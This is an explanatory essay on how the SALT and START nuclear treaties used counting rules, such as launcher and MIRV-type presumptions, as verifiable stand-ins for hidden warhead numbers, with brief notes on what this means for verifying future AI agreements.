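# Counting rules in SALT and START as proxies for unverifiable facts

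## What a counting rule is and why SALT needed one

A counting rule is a treaty provision that sets how an item counts toward a limit based on features the other side can observe, whatever the item's true state. The best-known examples come from agreements on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements in 1972 and 1979, and the first of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) followed in 1991. Both governments wanted to limit things they could not see, such as the number of warheads on a missile in its underground silo, so they agreed to count based on visible evidence, such as the silo itself or a test flight.

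Artificial intelligence raises the problem again, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the nuclear record to see how states might check an agreement on AI training. Baker notes that the two sides relied on satellites and presumably spies under some of the treaties, and added declarations and inspections under later ones. Counting rules date from the earlier period and stayed in use after declarations and inspections were added.

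### The weapons

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that can reach the other superpower's homeland. The negotiators of 1972 set the minimum range at about 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the mainland United States and the northwestern edge of the mainland Soviet Union. Most ICBMs stood in silos, vertical concrete shafts with heavy lids. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is carried in a tube in a submarine's hull. The launcher is the silo, the tube or, for a mobile missile, the vehicle. Heavy bombers are aircraft with enough range to carry nuclear weapons from one superpower to the other.

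A re-entry vehicle is the part of a missile that carries one warhead back through the atmosphere. Early missiles had one each. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, later allowed a single missile to strike several separate targets. After the main rocket motors burn out, a small manoeuvring stage, which engineers call the bus, adjusts its course before releasing each re-entry vehicle. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, recounts that the United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, partly because they could swamp a Soviet missile defence.

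After MIRVs were introduced, counting launchers no longer gave a fair idea of the number of warheads. Kissinger's office estimated in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that the new Minuteman III would increase the Minuteman force from about 1,100 re-entry vehicles to about 2,100 without adding a silo. Each Poseidon, the submarine counterpart, carried ten re-entry vehicles.

### What each side could see

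National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it uses to monitor a treaty without entering the other side's territory. By the early 1970s, satellite cameras could find silos under construction, measure their width, and count submarines in shipyards and ports. Bombers were also visible to satellites because they sat in the open on runways.

Flight tests revealed a different kind of information. A missile under test radios measurements to its engineers, including its acceleration, its fuel and the moment each stage separates. A foreign antenna in the right place can also receive this data, called telemetry. Radar follows the objects that come off the missile, and a bus that repeatedly pauses, turns and releases a re-entry vehicle is hard to mistake for anything else. Washington watched such tests closely. The *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird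 to President Nixon* (1969) relayed recent intelligence about test flights of the large Soviet SS-9 type across the USSR from the Tyuratam range.

Satellites could locate the missiles, and tests could show what a missile of a given type could carry. Neither could show what a particular missile was carrying on a given day, because the silo lid and nose cone hid the payload. The owner could also change the payload without altering anything visible from orbit.

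### Why neither side let inspectors in

States seldom agree to the obvious remedy, direct inspection, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why. An arms control deal must be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, but it must also leave the inspected state about as safe as before. Inspection helps meet the first requirement but can violate the second, because an inspector who comes to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how best to attack it or how weak its defences are. When one visit reveals both kinds of information, there may be no level of access that both sides would accept.

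They put this into a bargaining model. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side represents the temptation to cheat. There, λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, k is its cost, W is what the cheater could then expect from a confrontation, V is what it gets once the deal has collapsed, and δ is a discount on the future. On the left, S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race. The cheater loses its share of S if the effort succeeds, since the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the other side's own intelligence detects it. A failed effort is detected with probability τ. If λ is 0.1, the factor multiplying S (leaving δ aside) is 0.19 when τ is 0.1 and 0.91 when τ is 0.9. The same deal therefore deters cheating almost five times as strongly at the higher detection rate, without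 either side admitting inspectors.

In these terms, a counting rule moves the limit from an object with a τ near zero, the warheads under a nose cone, to one with a τ near one, the silo. The drawback is that any change the visible object does not reflect becomes legal.

Coe and Vaynman have good evidence that officials thought in these terms. In a 1951 report, the CIA weighed how thorough inspections would be against the American secrets they would expose. On their account, talks on a freeze failed in 1964 but fairly similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. Between the world wars, the great powers likewise limited large warships, which nobody could build unnoticed, but failed to limit armies and air forces. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, but only after negotiators had narrowed them enough to protect other military secrets.

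The Soviet half of this record is thinner, and for the early years it consists mostly of occasional public statements, such as a 1959 proposal at the United Nations. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block a deal because acceptable inspections are too weak to reassure them. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can itself make arms control possible. Whichever explanation is right, SALT would have no inspectors, and the negotiators had to work with what a satellite could count.

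### The 1972 Interim Agreement

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on May 26, 1972, alongside a treaty limiting missile defences. The agreement was to last five years, and the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it "essentially as a holding action", meant to allow time for a fuller treaty.

In the central provision of the *Interim Agreement* (1972; Federation of American Scientists' copy), the two sides promise not to start building additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. The text gives no number of ICBMs for either side. The familiar figures come from the Department of State's (1972) letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, which gives 1,054 American launchers and a Soviet total "estimated to be about 1,618". Kieninger puts the Soviet total at 1,607. Even for objects as conspicuous as silos, the Soviet count was an American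 estimate.

The submarine forces did get explicit ceilings, of 710 tubes on 44 modern submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union. To go above a baseline of 656 American and 740 Soviet tubes, each country had to retire an older tube, or an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964, for every new tube it added. These one-for-one trades left the total number of launchers unchanged, at 1,710 for the United States and roughly 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

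Launchers under construction also counted, so an unfinished silo added as much to the total as one with a missile ready to fire. Each side could finish any silo it was actively building on the day of signature, and the State Department's letter includes such silos in the Soviet figure. The United States had no ICBM launchers under construction, so on land the rule mattered only for the Soviet Union, which could not resume work it had suspended earlier.

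A country removed a launcher from the count by dismantling or destroying it. If a new submarine was replacing older launchers, the country had to start dismantling them by the day the submarine began sea trials. For the Soviet Union, this obligation began with its 741st submarine missile tube. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, was to settle the procedures.

All of this depended on each side having an unobstructed view of the other's forces. In Article V, each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to impede them. The article exempted existing construction and overhaul practices, which left a weakness, and the American delegation stated for the record that it was particularly concerned about submarines being fitted out or berthed under cover.

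The agreement's second proxy, silo size, worked less well. Washington worried about "heavy" missiles like the SS-9, which could lift many warheads. The two sides agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. They also agreed not to enlarge any silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent, which was supposed to limit the size of the missile inside. But they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation announced a definition based on volume, and the Soviet delegation declined to accept it. Within a few years the Soviet Union was replacing the light SS-11 with the considerably larger SS-19, and the Americans had only their unilateral statement to appeal to.

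The agreement counted launchers, so missiles in storage were not counted. Mobile ICBMs were not counted either, although the United States declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Test and training launchers were also excluded, subject to a promise not to increase their number significantly. Kissinger's office said bombers were left out because Moscow wanted to include every American aircraft that could deliver a nuclear weapon to Soviet territory, including those based in Europe, while excluding its own medium-range missiles. The office put the forces at about 450 American B-52s and 190 Soviet heavy bombers.

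The agreement also set no limits on MIRVs. The State Department's letter states that the United States could go on converting silos for Minuteman III and submarine tubes for Poseidon. Kieninger reports that in June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, tried to reassure Ronald Reagan with warhead totals of about 5,900 for the 1,710 American missiles and 3,700 for the Soviet side. Because the agreement counted only launchers, in which the Soviet Union led by 38 percent, it did not reflect the 59 percent American lead in warheads by Haig's figures.

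### The MIRV ban that neither side could check

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a MIRV ban in 1970. In March, Nixon asked for four negotiating options, one of which would have banned MIRVs (Office of the Historian, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, 1970). The United States then proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, but allow production. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, with no inspection.

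Radars and antennas could detect tests, but production happened indoors, and the warheads deployed on a missile were hidden under its nose cone. Spiers (1970) had written in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum, that nobody could adequately verify a ban on deployment alone, except perhaps through random inspection of deployed warheads, which the other side would almost certainly refuse. Verification would have to rest on flight tests. Yet deployment, which neither side could check, was the only activity that both proposals covered.

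Kissinger's office later described testing and deployment as "essentially the most verifiable activities" and blamed the Soviet counterproposal for the failure. The description was right about testing but greatly overstated how verifiable deployment was.

Kieninger goes further and argues that the White House added the inspection demand so that Moscow would refuse. He has a fair amount of evidence. Nixon wanted to keep his MIRVs. John McCloy, who chaired a presidential advisory committee on arms control, complained to him that the demand made the American offer look unreasonable, and both McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own science advisers thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspections. Spiers's memorandum also supports Kieninger's argument, since a test ban removes much of the need to look inside silos. But the Pentagon disagreed about how far Soviet testing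 had already gone and doubted that the United States could keep track of Soviet missile defences, which would be harder to penetrate without MIRVs.

A better offer might not have succeeded. By March 1970, Spiers wrote, the United States had tested enough to deploy MIRVs without further flight tests, so a test ban would have kept the Soviet Union behind. He foresaw that Moscow might refuse for that reason. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had warned in 1969 that by leaving some weapons unlimited "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

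### The four parts of a counting rule

The launcher count of 1972 has four parts that recur in every later case. The hidden fact is how many missiles stand ready to fire, and the observable sign is the silo or submarine tube. A presumption connects the two. Each launcher counts as one, whether it is loaded or empty, finished or half built, and the owner cannot rebut this. The fourth part is a way for an item to stop counting, which for a launcher is dismantling under agreed procedures that the other side can watch from above.

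The sign a counting rule relies on must be hard to hide, or the owner will hide it. If the sign is only loosely related to the hidden fact, as silo width was to missile weight, the count can be perfectly accurate and still miss what people were worried about. The rule also needs a usable way to remove weapons from the count, or weapons the owner has given up will still count against its limit.

Since the presumption ignores the true state of each item, it will sometimes be wrong. If a treaty attributes three warheads to each missile of a certain type, ten such missiles count as 30 warheads. If the owner has put three warheads on six of them and one on each of the other four, the true number is 22, and the treaty overcounts by eight. If the owner has put four on each missile, the true number is 40, and the treaty undercounts by ten. The 1972 rule could also err in both directions. It overcounted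 ready missiles when a silo was empty, and it undercounted the missiles the owner could fire when a spare was stored beside a silo for a quick reload.

An overcount hurts the owner, which uses up part of its allowance on warheads it does not have. The owner may accept that to keep inspectors out. An undercount hurts the rival, which faces more weapons than the ceiling suggests. It is much harder to see why the rival would accept this, unless it gains something elsewhere in the bargain or has an undercount of its own to protect.

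At Vladivostok in November 1974, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the two sides agreed on a framework that limited each to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRVed systems. To apply the second limit, they had to determine which missiles had MIRVs. SALT II classified missiles by type, based on flight tests. Inspectors did not check the number of warheads on an individual missile against a declared figure until New START.

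| Agreement | Signed | What it counted | Entered into force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Fixed ICBM launchers, submarine tubes, modern missile submarines | Yes, October 1972 |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings for MIRVed missiles | No |
| START I | July 1991 | Deployed missiles with their launchers, heavy bombers, attributed warheads | Yes, December 1994; expired December 2009 |
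| START II | January 1993 | Warheads, with a ban on MIRVed ICBMs | No |
| Moscow Treaty | May 2002 | Strategic nuclear warheads, with no agreed counting rule | Yes, June 2003; replaced February 2011 |
| New START | April 2010 | Deployed missiles and bombers, launchers, actual warheads on missiles, one warhead per bomber | Yes, February 2011; expired February 2026 |

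## SALT II: every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads counts as having them

The Vladivostok ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed systems did not settle how to tell which Soviet missiles counted toward it. The hardest case was the SS-18, the successor to the heavy SS-9. Soviet engineers had developed one version with a single warhead and another with several, and the United States could not tell which version was in a silo.

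The SS-18 mattered because of its throw-weight, the load a missile can send towards its targets. A Defense Department history of the period describes the new Soviet missiles' combination of large throw-weight, better accuracy and MIRVs as an emerging threat to the Minuteman force.

Henry Kissinger suggested a rough answer in September 1973, more than a year before Vladivostok, when he discussed MIRV limits with the Verification Panel, the interagency committee that prepared American positions for SALT. According to *SALT Verification Panel Meeting* (Weiss, 1973), he argued that any MIRV ceiling would have to cap the new Soviet missiles as a group, including any that carried a single warhead.

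### Drafting the rule

The National Security Council discussed the problem on January 29, 1975, two days before the talks resumed in Geneva. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, proposed that a deployed missile "of a type flight tested as a MIRVed missile will be counted as MIRVed", even if a single-warhead version also existed.

Kissinger expected no trouble over two other new Soviet missiles, the SS-17 and SS-19, because he believed they had no single-warhead version. But Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told the meeting that every SS-18 deployed so far was probably the single-warhead version, since the multiple-warhead version had not been tested enough. When Kissinger presented his rule, it would therefore have counted these SS-18s as MIRVed, although the CIA believed each had one warhead. The minutes record no objection to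 this. The agreement was to run until the end of 1985, and the missiles' silos could hold something else by then.

Kissinger said that unless Moscow could suggest some new device, the United States would have to count every SS-18, and that "even on-site inspection would not help as much". He did not explain why, but a later Congressional Research Service analysis gives a good reason. Inspections would settle doubts about extra warheads only if they were comprehensive and repeated (Lowenthal 1982, *The START Proposal*), since one visit shows only what a missile is carrying that day.

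A full MIRV development programme needed 15 to 20 flights, and Kissinger admitted that he had at first been willing to allow a few MIRV tests before a missile counted. The Verification Panel talked him out of it by describing how the Soviet Union could exploit the allowance. If the treaty permitted five MIRV tests, the Soviet Union could fly the bus repeatedly with only one warhead aboard and save the five permitted flights for full loads. It would then have a working MIRV system that did not count. Closing this loophole would have required a definition of a MIRV test that covered flights releasing only one warhead, so the panel preferred to count a missile after a single MIRV test.

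President Ford asked whether the test had to succeed. Kissinger answered only that a single test would count. He said that if Moscow made a fuss, the United States might have to accept a higher number of tests, but no more than five.

The single-test trigger also works with much poorer intelligence. Suppose American sensors recognise a MIRV release in only one test out of five, independently of the other tests. Over a programme of 15 tests, the chance of detecting at least one release is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 percent. If the rule allowed five MIRV tests before it applied, the United States would have to detect six, and the chance would fall to about 6 percent. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a change in test practice, such as encrypting the missile's radio signals, could impair detection in every test.

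Kissinger also argued, too strongly, that only a cheat would object to the single-test rule, since nobody has a reason to test MIRVs on a missile meant to carry one warhead. One MIRV test reclassifies every missile of the type, including those already in silos, so a state that had honestly built both single-warhead and MIRV versions of one missile had an obvious reason to object. The Soviet Union had built both versions of the SS-18.

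### Getting Moscow to agree

Scowcroft (1975), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, told Vice President Rockefeller that the American delegation would first describe the verification problems it foresaw and try to draw out Soviet ideas before putting a package together. Kissinger suspected that the Soviet leadership had not focused on the counting rules at all, although he had explained them many times to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador.

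There was some reason to expect eventual agreement. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wondered whether the Soviet Union would replace its single-warhead SS-18s with MIRVed ones before it neared the ceiling of 1,320, which would eliminate the overcount without an argument. Kissinger thought Moscow might have decided that the ceiling was high enough.

Moscow still took about 20 months to accept the rule. In January 1976, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger reported Dobrynin's view that Moscow would accept no MIRV counting rule without limits on cruise missiles. At the end of September 1976, the Soviet delegation in Geneva indicated that it would count all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers under the 1,320 limit, apart from those at two missile fields that needed separate treatment. Iklé, in *Memorandum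 From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, called this a major step and noted that the delegation had not tied it to cruise missiles. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser, forwarded the memorandum with a note saying that the link evidently still existed. Whether or not it did, Moscow had treated the rule as a concession for which it wanted something in return, as one would expect from the side with most of the launchers that would be overcounted.

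### What the treaty says

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The rule appears in Article II(5) and its agreed statements. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) prints the agreed statements under each article in its *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979). Article II(5) defines MIRV launchers as launchers of types "developed and tested" for MIRVed missiles. The Second Agreed Statement defines a MIRVed missile as one of a type that has flown with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, "regardless of whether or not" it has also flown with a single re-entry vehicle. The treaty therefore kept Kissinger's single-test trigger but not the fallback.

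The statement names the types that already qualified. The American types were the Minuteman III, Poseidon C-3 and Trident C-4. The Soviet types, with the American names in parentheses, were the RS-16 (SS-17), RS-18 (SS-19), RS-20 (SS-18) and RSM-50 (SS-N-18).

"Independently targetable" needed a definition because some older missiles scattered several re-entry vehicles around one target. Under the Third Agreed Statement, re-entry vehicles count as independently targetable if devices on the bus or on the vehicles steer them to separate aim points along unrelated trajectories. The Soviet Union had three of these older missiles, variants of the SS-9, SS-11 and SS-N-6. In 1975 the Verification Panel considered a rule that would count modified versions of them as MIRVed, but dropped it because covert improvement seemed very unlikely.

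A type rule also has to define a type, or an owner could rename a missile to escape its test record. Article IV(9) allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, a light one. A missile was new if it differed from existing types in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Under a further understanding, a missile could fall outside the five percent without becoming a new type if it was lighter only because it carried fewer re-entry vehicles. The single-warhead SS-18 therefore belonged to the same type as the SS-18s with multiple warheads, however much lighter its load.

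The treaty used this classification in a set of nested ceilings, which Article V sets out in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Each side could have 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers of MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 could be launchers of MIRVed ICBMs. (The 1,200 also included MIRVed ballistic missiles carried on aircraft.)

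None of these ceilings limited warheads, so a missile with three re-entry vehicles counted the same as a missile with ten. Article IV(10) separately forbade either side to test or deploy an existing ICBM type with more re-entry vehicles than that type had carried in any test by May 1, 1979. Submarine missiles had a looser cap of 14, the most that any submarine missile on either side had carried in a test.

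| Missile | Most re-entry vehicles in a test by May 1979 | Most allowed under SALT II |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land) | 7 | 3, by a separate American commitment |
| Poseidon C-3 (US, submarine) | 14 | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (US, submarine) | 7 | 14 |
| SS-17 / RS-16 (Soviet, land) | 4 | 4 |
| SS-19 / RS-18 (Soviet, land) | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 / RS-20 (Soviet, land) | 10 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 / RSM-50 (Soviet, submarine) | 7 | 14 |

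A missile can be tested with more warheads than it carries when deployed. The United States had flight-tested Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. In a common understanding attached to Article IV(10), it agreed not to test or deploy the missile with more than three while the treaty lasted.

### Why empty manoeuvres counted

A country could evade a cap based on tests by simulating extra warhead releases. Suppose Soviet engineers wanted an SS-18 with 14 warheads. They could fly it with the permitted ten, then have the bus turn, aim and go through the motions of release four more times with nothing left to drop. The count of re-entry vehicles would still be ten, but the engineers would learn most of what they needed to know, including whether the bus had enough fuel and whether its guidance stayed accurate to the end.

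The treaty therefore capped the number of releasing procedures in a test at the number of re-entry vehicles allowed. A procedure was any manoeuvre for aiming and releasing a re-entry vehicle, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released or dispensed". Releasing decoys did not count if it looked different from releasing a re-entry vehicle. Lowenthal cites reports that the Soviet Union had tested the SS-18 in a way that would let it dispense 14 re-entry vehicles, four more than the treaty counted it as carrying.

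This provision also largely closed the loophole that had worried the Verification Panel in 1975, that a bus could be tested in the manoeuvres for releasing several warheads while carrying only one. The counting rule treated a missile as MIRVed only if it had released two or more re-entry vehicles, but this provision made a flight with too many empty manoeuvres a violation.

Another statement required that, if an existing type of ICBM carried a single re-entry vehicle and a device for targeting it, the re-entry vehicle weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. A small re-entry vehicle on a large targeting device would have left ample room to add others.

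### An example with 100 missiles

Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 missiles of a MIRV-tested type in silos, of which 60 carry ten warheads each and 40 carry one. The treaty counts all 100 as MIRVed, 40 more than the true number. They take up 100 of the Soviet Union's 820 places for MIRVed ICBMs, so it has 720 left for other types, 40 fewer than an accurate count would leave.

Suppose the Soviet Union secretly puts ten warheads on each of the 40 missiles. The real number of warheads rises from 640 to 1,000, but the count stays at 100. This breaks no rule, so American intelligence has no violation to look for.

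Under a treaty that relied on the owner's word, the Soviet Union could fill all 820 places with missiles it declared as MIRVed, deploy the same 40 missiles alongside them as single-warhead missiles, and then secretly refit the 40 with MIRVs. It would have 860 MIRVed ICBMs under a ceiling of 820, and the United States would have no way to prove it. The type rule counts the 40 toward the 820 from the start, so the Soviet Union would gain nothing by secretly refitting them. The rule also has a small drawback for the United States, which has to plan against 1,000 warheads when it may be facing 640.

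The rule also gives the owner a reason to fill every missile, because a single-warhead missile uses up as much of the allowance as a ten-warhead one. Lowenthal raised a similar objection in 1982 to counting warheads at their tested maximum. The incentive was evidently not overwhelming, because Lowenthal's figures imply that 58 of the 308 SS-18s carried only one warhead, while 225 carried eight and 25 carried ten. The rule therefore overcounted MIRVed launchers by 58, or about 7 percent of the 820 allowed.

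The rule was easy to accept because SALT II's ceilings were high. In a 1975 council discussion of disguised silos, Duckett had remarked that with MIRV numbers so high the Soviet Union had no real motive to cheat, but that reductions would change the problem. Lowenthal's calculations for Ronald Reagan's first START proposal suggest he was right. That proposal would have limited each side to 2,500 warheads on ICBMs. Counted at seven warheads each, the maximum tested, the 550 Minuteman IIIs alone would have totaled 3,850, though they carried 1,650. START I, the treaty that came out of those talks, dealt with this by attributing an agreed number of warheads to each missile type.

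### Encrypted telemetry

A rule triggered by flight tests depends on whether the other side can observe them. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defence, told the Senate that a new weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. Part of that monitoring relied on intercepted telemetry, which the missile's engineers could encrypt.

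American officials expected this and at first chose to say nothing. At the January 1975 meeting, some wanted to tell Moscow that encrypted telemetry was incompatible with verification. Kissinger objected that "we would have to tell them what we know". James Schlesinger, then secretary of defence, suggested a vaguer ban on changes in flight-test procedures, which might give the United States some leverage without revealing much.

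The issue became public over the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile built from parts of an intercontinental one. Critics charged that the Soviet Union had encrypted its test data, in breach of the 1972 ban on concealment. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reports that American analysts later decoded the signals and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. If the Soviet Union replaced the ballast with fuel, the SS-20 could reach intercontinental range. The State Department answered that there was no evidence of such a conversion, and that the United States would detect the long-range tests a conversion would require. It also cleared the Soviet Union of using encryption to impede verification of the 1972 agreements. The story is awkward for both sides, because the Soviet Union was encrypting data that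 mattered but the encryption had not worked.

SALT II settled the matter with a compromise that allowed encryption unless it hid something the other side needed to check compliance. Article XV repeats the ban on deliberate concealment that impedes verification, and a common understanding attached to it extends the ban to "telemetry encryption, whenever such denial impedes verification". A government that thought the other side had broken this rule could complain to the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides would negotiate. Lowenthal stresses that the commission was not a court, and it neither heard evidence nor gave verdicts.

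The weakness of this arrangement is that a government can show that encryption impedes verification only by saying which measurements it needs and cannot get, which also implies which ones it can. Kissinger raised this objection in 1975, and the compromise did not resolve it. In the years after the signing, critics often charged that Soviet encryption was impeding verification, and American officials denied that it had.

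Encrypting telemetry threatened the count of MIRVed missiles under the type rule less than it threatened the five percent limits on new types and the weight limits on re-entry vehicles. Lowenthal notes that radar and other sensors could observe the release of MIRVs even when a test never left Soviet territory. Throw-weight was much harder to measure, because an estimate required following the missile from launch to re-entry and relied largely on intercepted telemetry.

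### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty also relied on tests, with worse results. Both sides had many ordinary air-defence missiles and radars that might also work as missile defences. Article VI therefore barred both sides from giving such equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing it "in an ABM mode".

The two governments had not agreed on what that phrase covered. In April 1972 the United States announced its own interpretation, under which testing an interceptor at altitudes that made no sense for air defence would be one sign of a violation. The Soviet Union held that other kinds of radar could operate during missile tests for range safety and data collection.

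The dispute was over the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile deployed around some 110 urban areas. In 1973 reports emerged that its radar might have been tracking ballistic missiles as they re-entered the atmosphere over a test range. The United States protested, and the State Department later reported that the activity had stopped shortly afterwards. It added that American intelligence had never seen the SA-5 missile itself tested against a ballistic missile. The Heritage Foundation was not reassured, finding it strange that the Soviet Union would test the radar in this way but not the missile. It also cited intelligence sources for the claim that the Soviet Union had carried out more than a dozen radar tests before the American protest, enough to collect whatever data it wanted.

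The think tank had a point about timing, and the SALT II rule handled it better. Under the ABM Treaty, a test was a suspected violation and the remedy was to stop, but by then the engineers had their data. Under SALT II, a MIRV test was legal, but it permanently changed how the missile type was counted, and stopping after a dozen flights would not have undone that. The SALT II trigger was also much harder to explain away. A radar switched on during a missile test may have an innocent purpose, but sending two re-entry vehicles from one bus to separate targets is a MIRV test.

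### Could anyone verify SALT II?

By the time Carter signed the treaty, critics were arguing that it could not be verified. The Heritage Foundation's paper argued that the Soviet Union had exploited the vague language of the 1972 agreements as far as it legally could, and expected it to do so again. Schlesinger had given Ford a similar warning in private. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1975), he says Moscow "will exploit every ambiguity" and urges the delegation to make the text as precise as it can. SALT II's agreed statements are long partly because they answer this complaint. A phrase like "flight-tested with two or more" leaves much less room for dispute than "heavy" did in 1972.

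The Heritage Foundation reports that in February 1978 the Carter administration conceded that some cheating might escape detection, but argued that any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance would be discovered in time for a response. Specialists had dropped the word "verifiability" for this reason. They asked instead whether verification was adequate, and graded their confidence from high to very low. For the type rule, confidence could reasonably be high, since a hidden MIRV programme would have to go unnoticed through 15 or more test flights.

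A more damaging criticism was that the rule ignored reloading. In December 1978 a House Armed Services Committee panel warned that the Soviet Union could already reload the silos of its SS-17s and SS-18s, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts. These missiles were cold-launched, meaning that they rose clear of the silo before their engines fired, so the silo could be used again. A silo that could be reloaded still counted only once, as it had in 1972. SALT II banned rapid-reload systems and limited storage at launch sites to normal deployment needs, which it defined as one missile per launcher. It did not define "rapid", which the Americans informally took to mean under 24 hours. Intelligence agencies were still arguing in 1982 about how fast the Soviet Union could reload in wartime, so neither the panel nor its opponents had much evidence.

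The Soviet Union could have objected to the commitment on Minuteman III, because the United States had shown in tests that the missile could carry seven re-entry vehicles and a satellite could not confirm that it carried three. Moscow accepted the American statement anyway. It may have had less reason to worry than Washington would have had in its place, because the Soviet Union had other ways to check on American forces, "including our Congressional testimony", as Schlesinger told the council in 1975. Lowenthal doubted that either government would accept such a statement once reductions had made each hidden warhead matter more.

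## SALT II: silos and submarines that look alike

The missile type rule determined which missiles counted as MIRVed, but not which silos held them. The SS-19 counted as MIRVed and the older SS-11 did not, but both fit in SS-19-type silos. If the treaty had classified only missiles, the Soviet Union could have claimed that any number of these silos held SS-11s, and the United States could not have checked. SALT II therefore added a second presumption, this one about launchers.

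### How the launcher rule worked

Article II(5), in the text that FAS reproduces, sets out the rule in three steps. It treats a launcher that "contains or launches" a MIRVed missile as one developed and tested for MIRVs, and then treats every other launcher of the same type the same way. All of them, except test and training launchers, count toward the MIRV ceilings. The treaty used the same steps to decide what was an ICBM launcher, and it had to exempt 177 disused American launchers for the early Atlas and Titan I missiles.

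At first, in January 1975, American officials wanted to count every ICBM launcher of a type modified to take MIRVed missiles. Kissinger's talking points described watching for such changes as "our basic means" of verifying how many MIRVed ICBMs the Soviet Union had, because analysts believed that each new Soviet missile required silo changes they could identify.

But a country may also rebuild a silo to protect it better against a nearby explosion. Deepening an SS-11 silo by a few feet, for whatever reason, might make it fit the MIRVed SS-17. The Verification Panel therefore considered counting any silo whose length or diameter changed. In the end, SALT II capped the growth of a silo's internal volume at 32 percent. A silo's volume grows by that much if its diameter increases by 15 percent, the most the 1972 agreement allowed, and its depth stays the same (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

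The launcher rule also makes cheating riskier. Suppose a country has 200 launchers of a type that does not count, and it hides MIRVed missiles in 20 of them. If nobody finds out, it gains 20 uncounted missiles. If the other side can establish that even one launcher holds a MIRVed missile, all 200 count, which is 180 more than the true number. If the country values a hidden missile and a lost place under the limit equally, it loses on average when the chance of discovery is above 10 percent, the point at which the expected gain (0.9 × 20) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 180).

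An honest country with a mixture of missiles in similar silos faces the same charge, and in January 1975 the United States was about to have such a mixture.

### Fifty missiles in a field of 200

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had 200 Minuteman silos spread over 23,500 square miles, according to the base's *341st Missile Wing History*. The silos held the single-warhead Minuteman II. The Air Force already had 500 MIRVed Minuteman IIIs at other bases and planned to put the last 50 in one of Malmstrom's squadrons. The Minuteman III fit in the existing silos, and Kissinger told the National Security Council that Minuteman II and Minuteman III silos looked the same from the outside.

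One rule under discussion would have counted every launcher at a missile complex as MIRVed if any launcher there was. This would have protected the United States against Soviet MIRVed missiles hidden among others at the same base. But it would also have counted 200 American launchers at Malmstrom as MIRVed when only 50 were, which would have used up 150 extra places under the ceiling of 1,320. Kissinger said that under this rule the United States would have to retire some Poseidons or Minuteman IIIs once it had deployed its sixth Trident submarine.

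His arithmetic can be reconstructed. The Navy's Poseidon submarines had 496 tubes, and each Trident submarine would have 24.

| What Moscow might count | Minuteman places used | Places left after Poseidon | Trident submarines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the real Minuteman IIIs | 550 | 274 | 11 |
| The last 50 moved to a field of 150 silos, all counted | 650 | 174 | 7 |
| All 200 silos at Malmstrom | 700 | 124 | 5 |
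| Every Minuteman silo | 1,000 | None (176 over the ceiling) | 0 |

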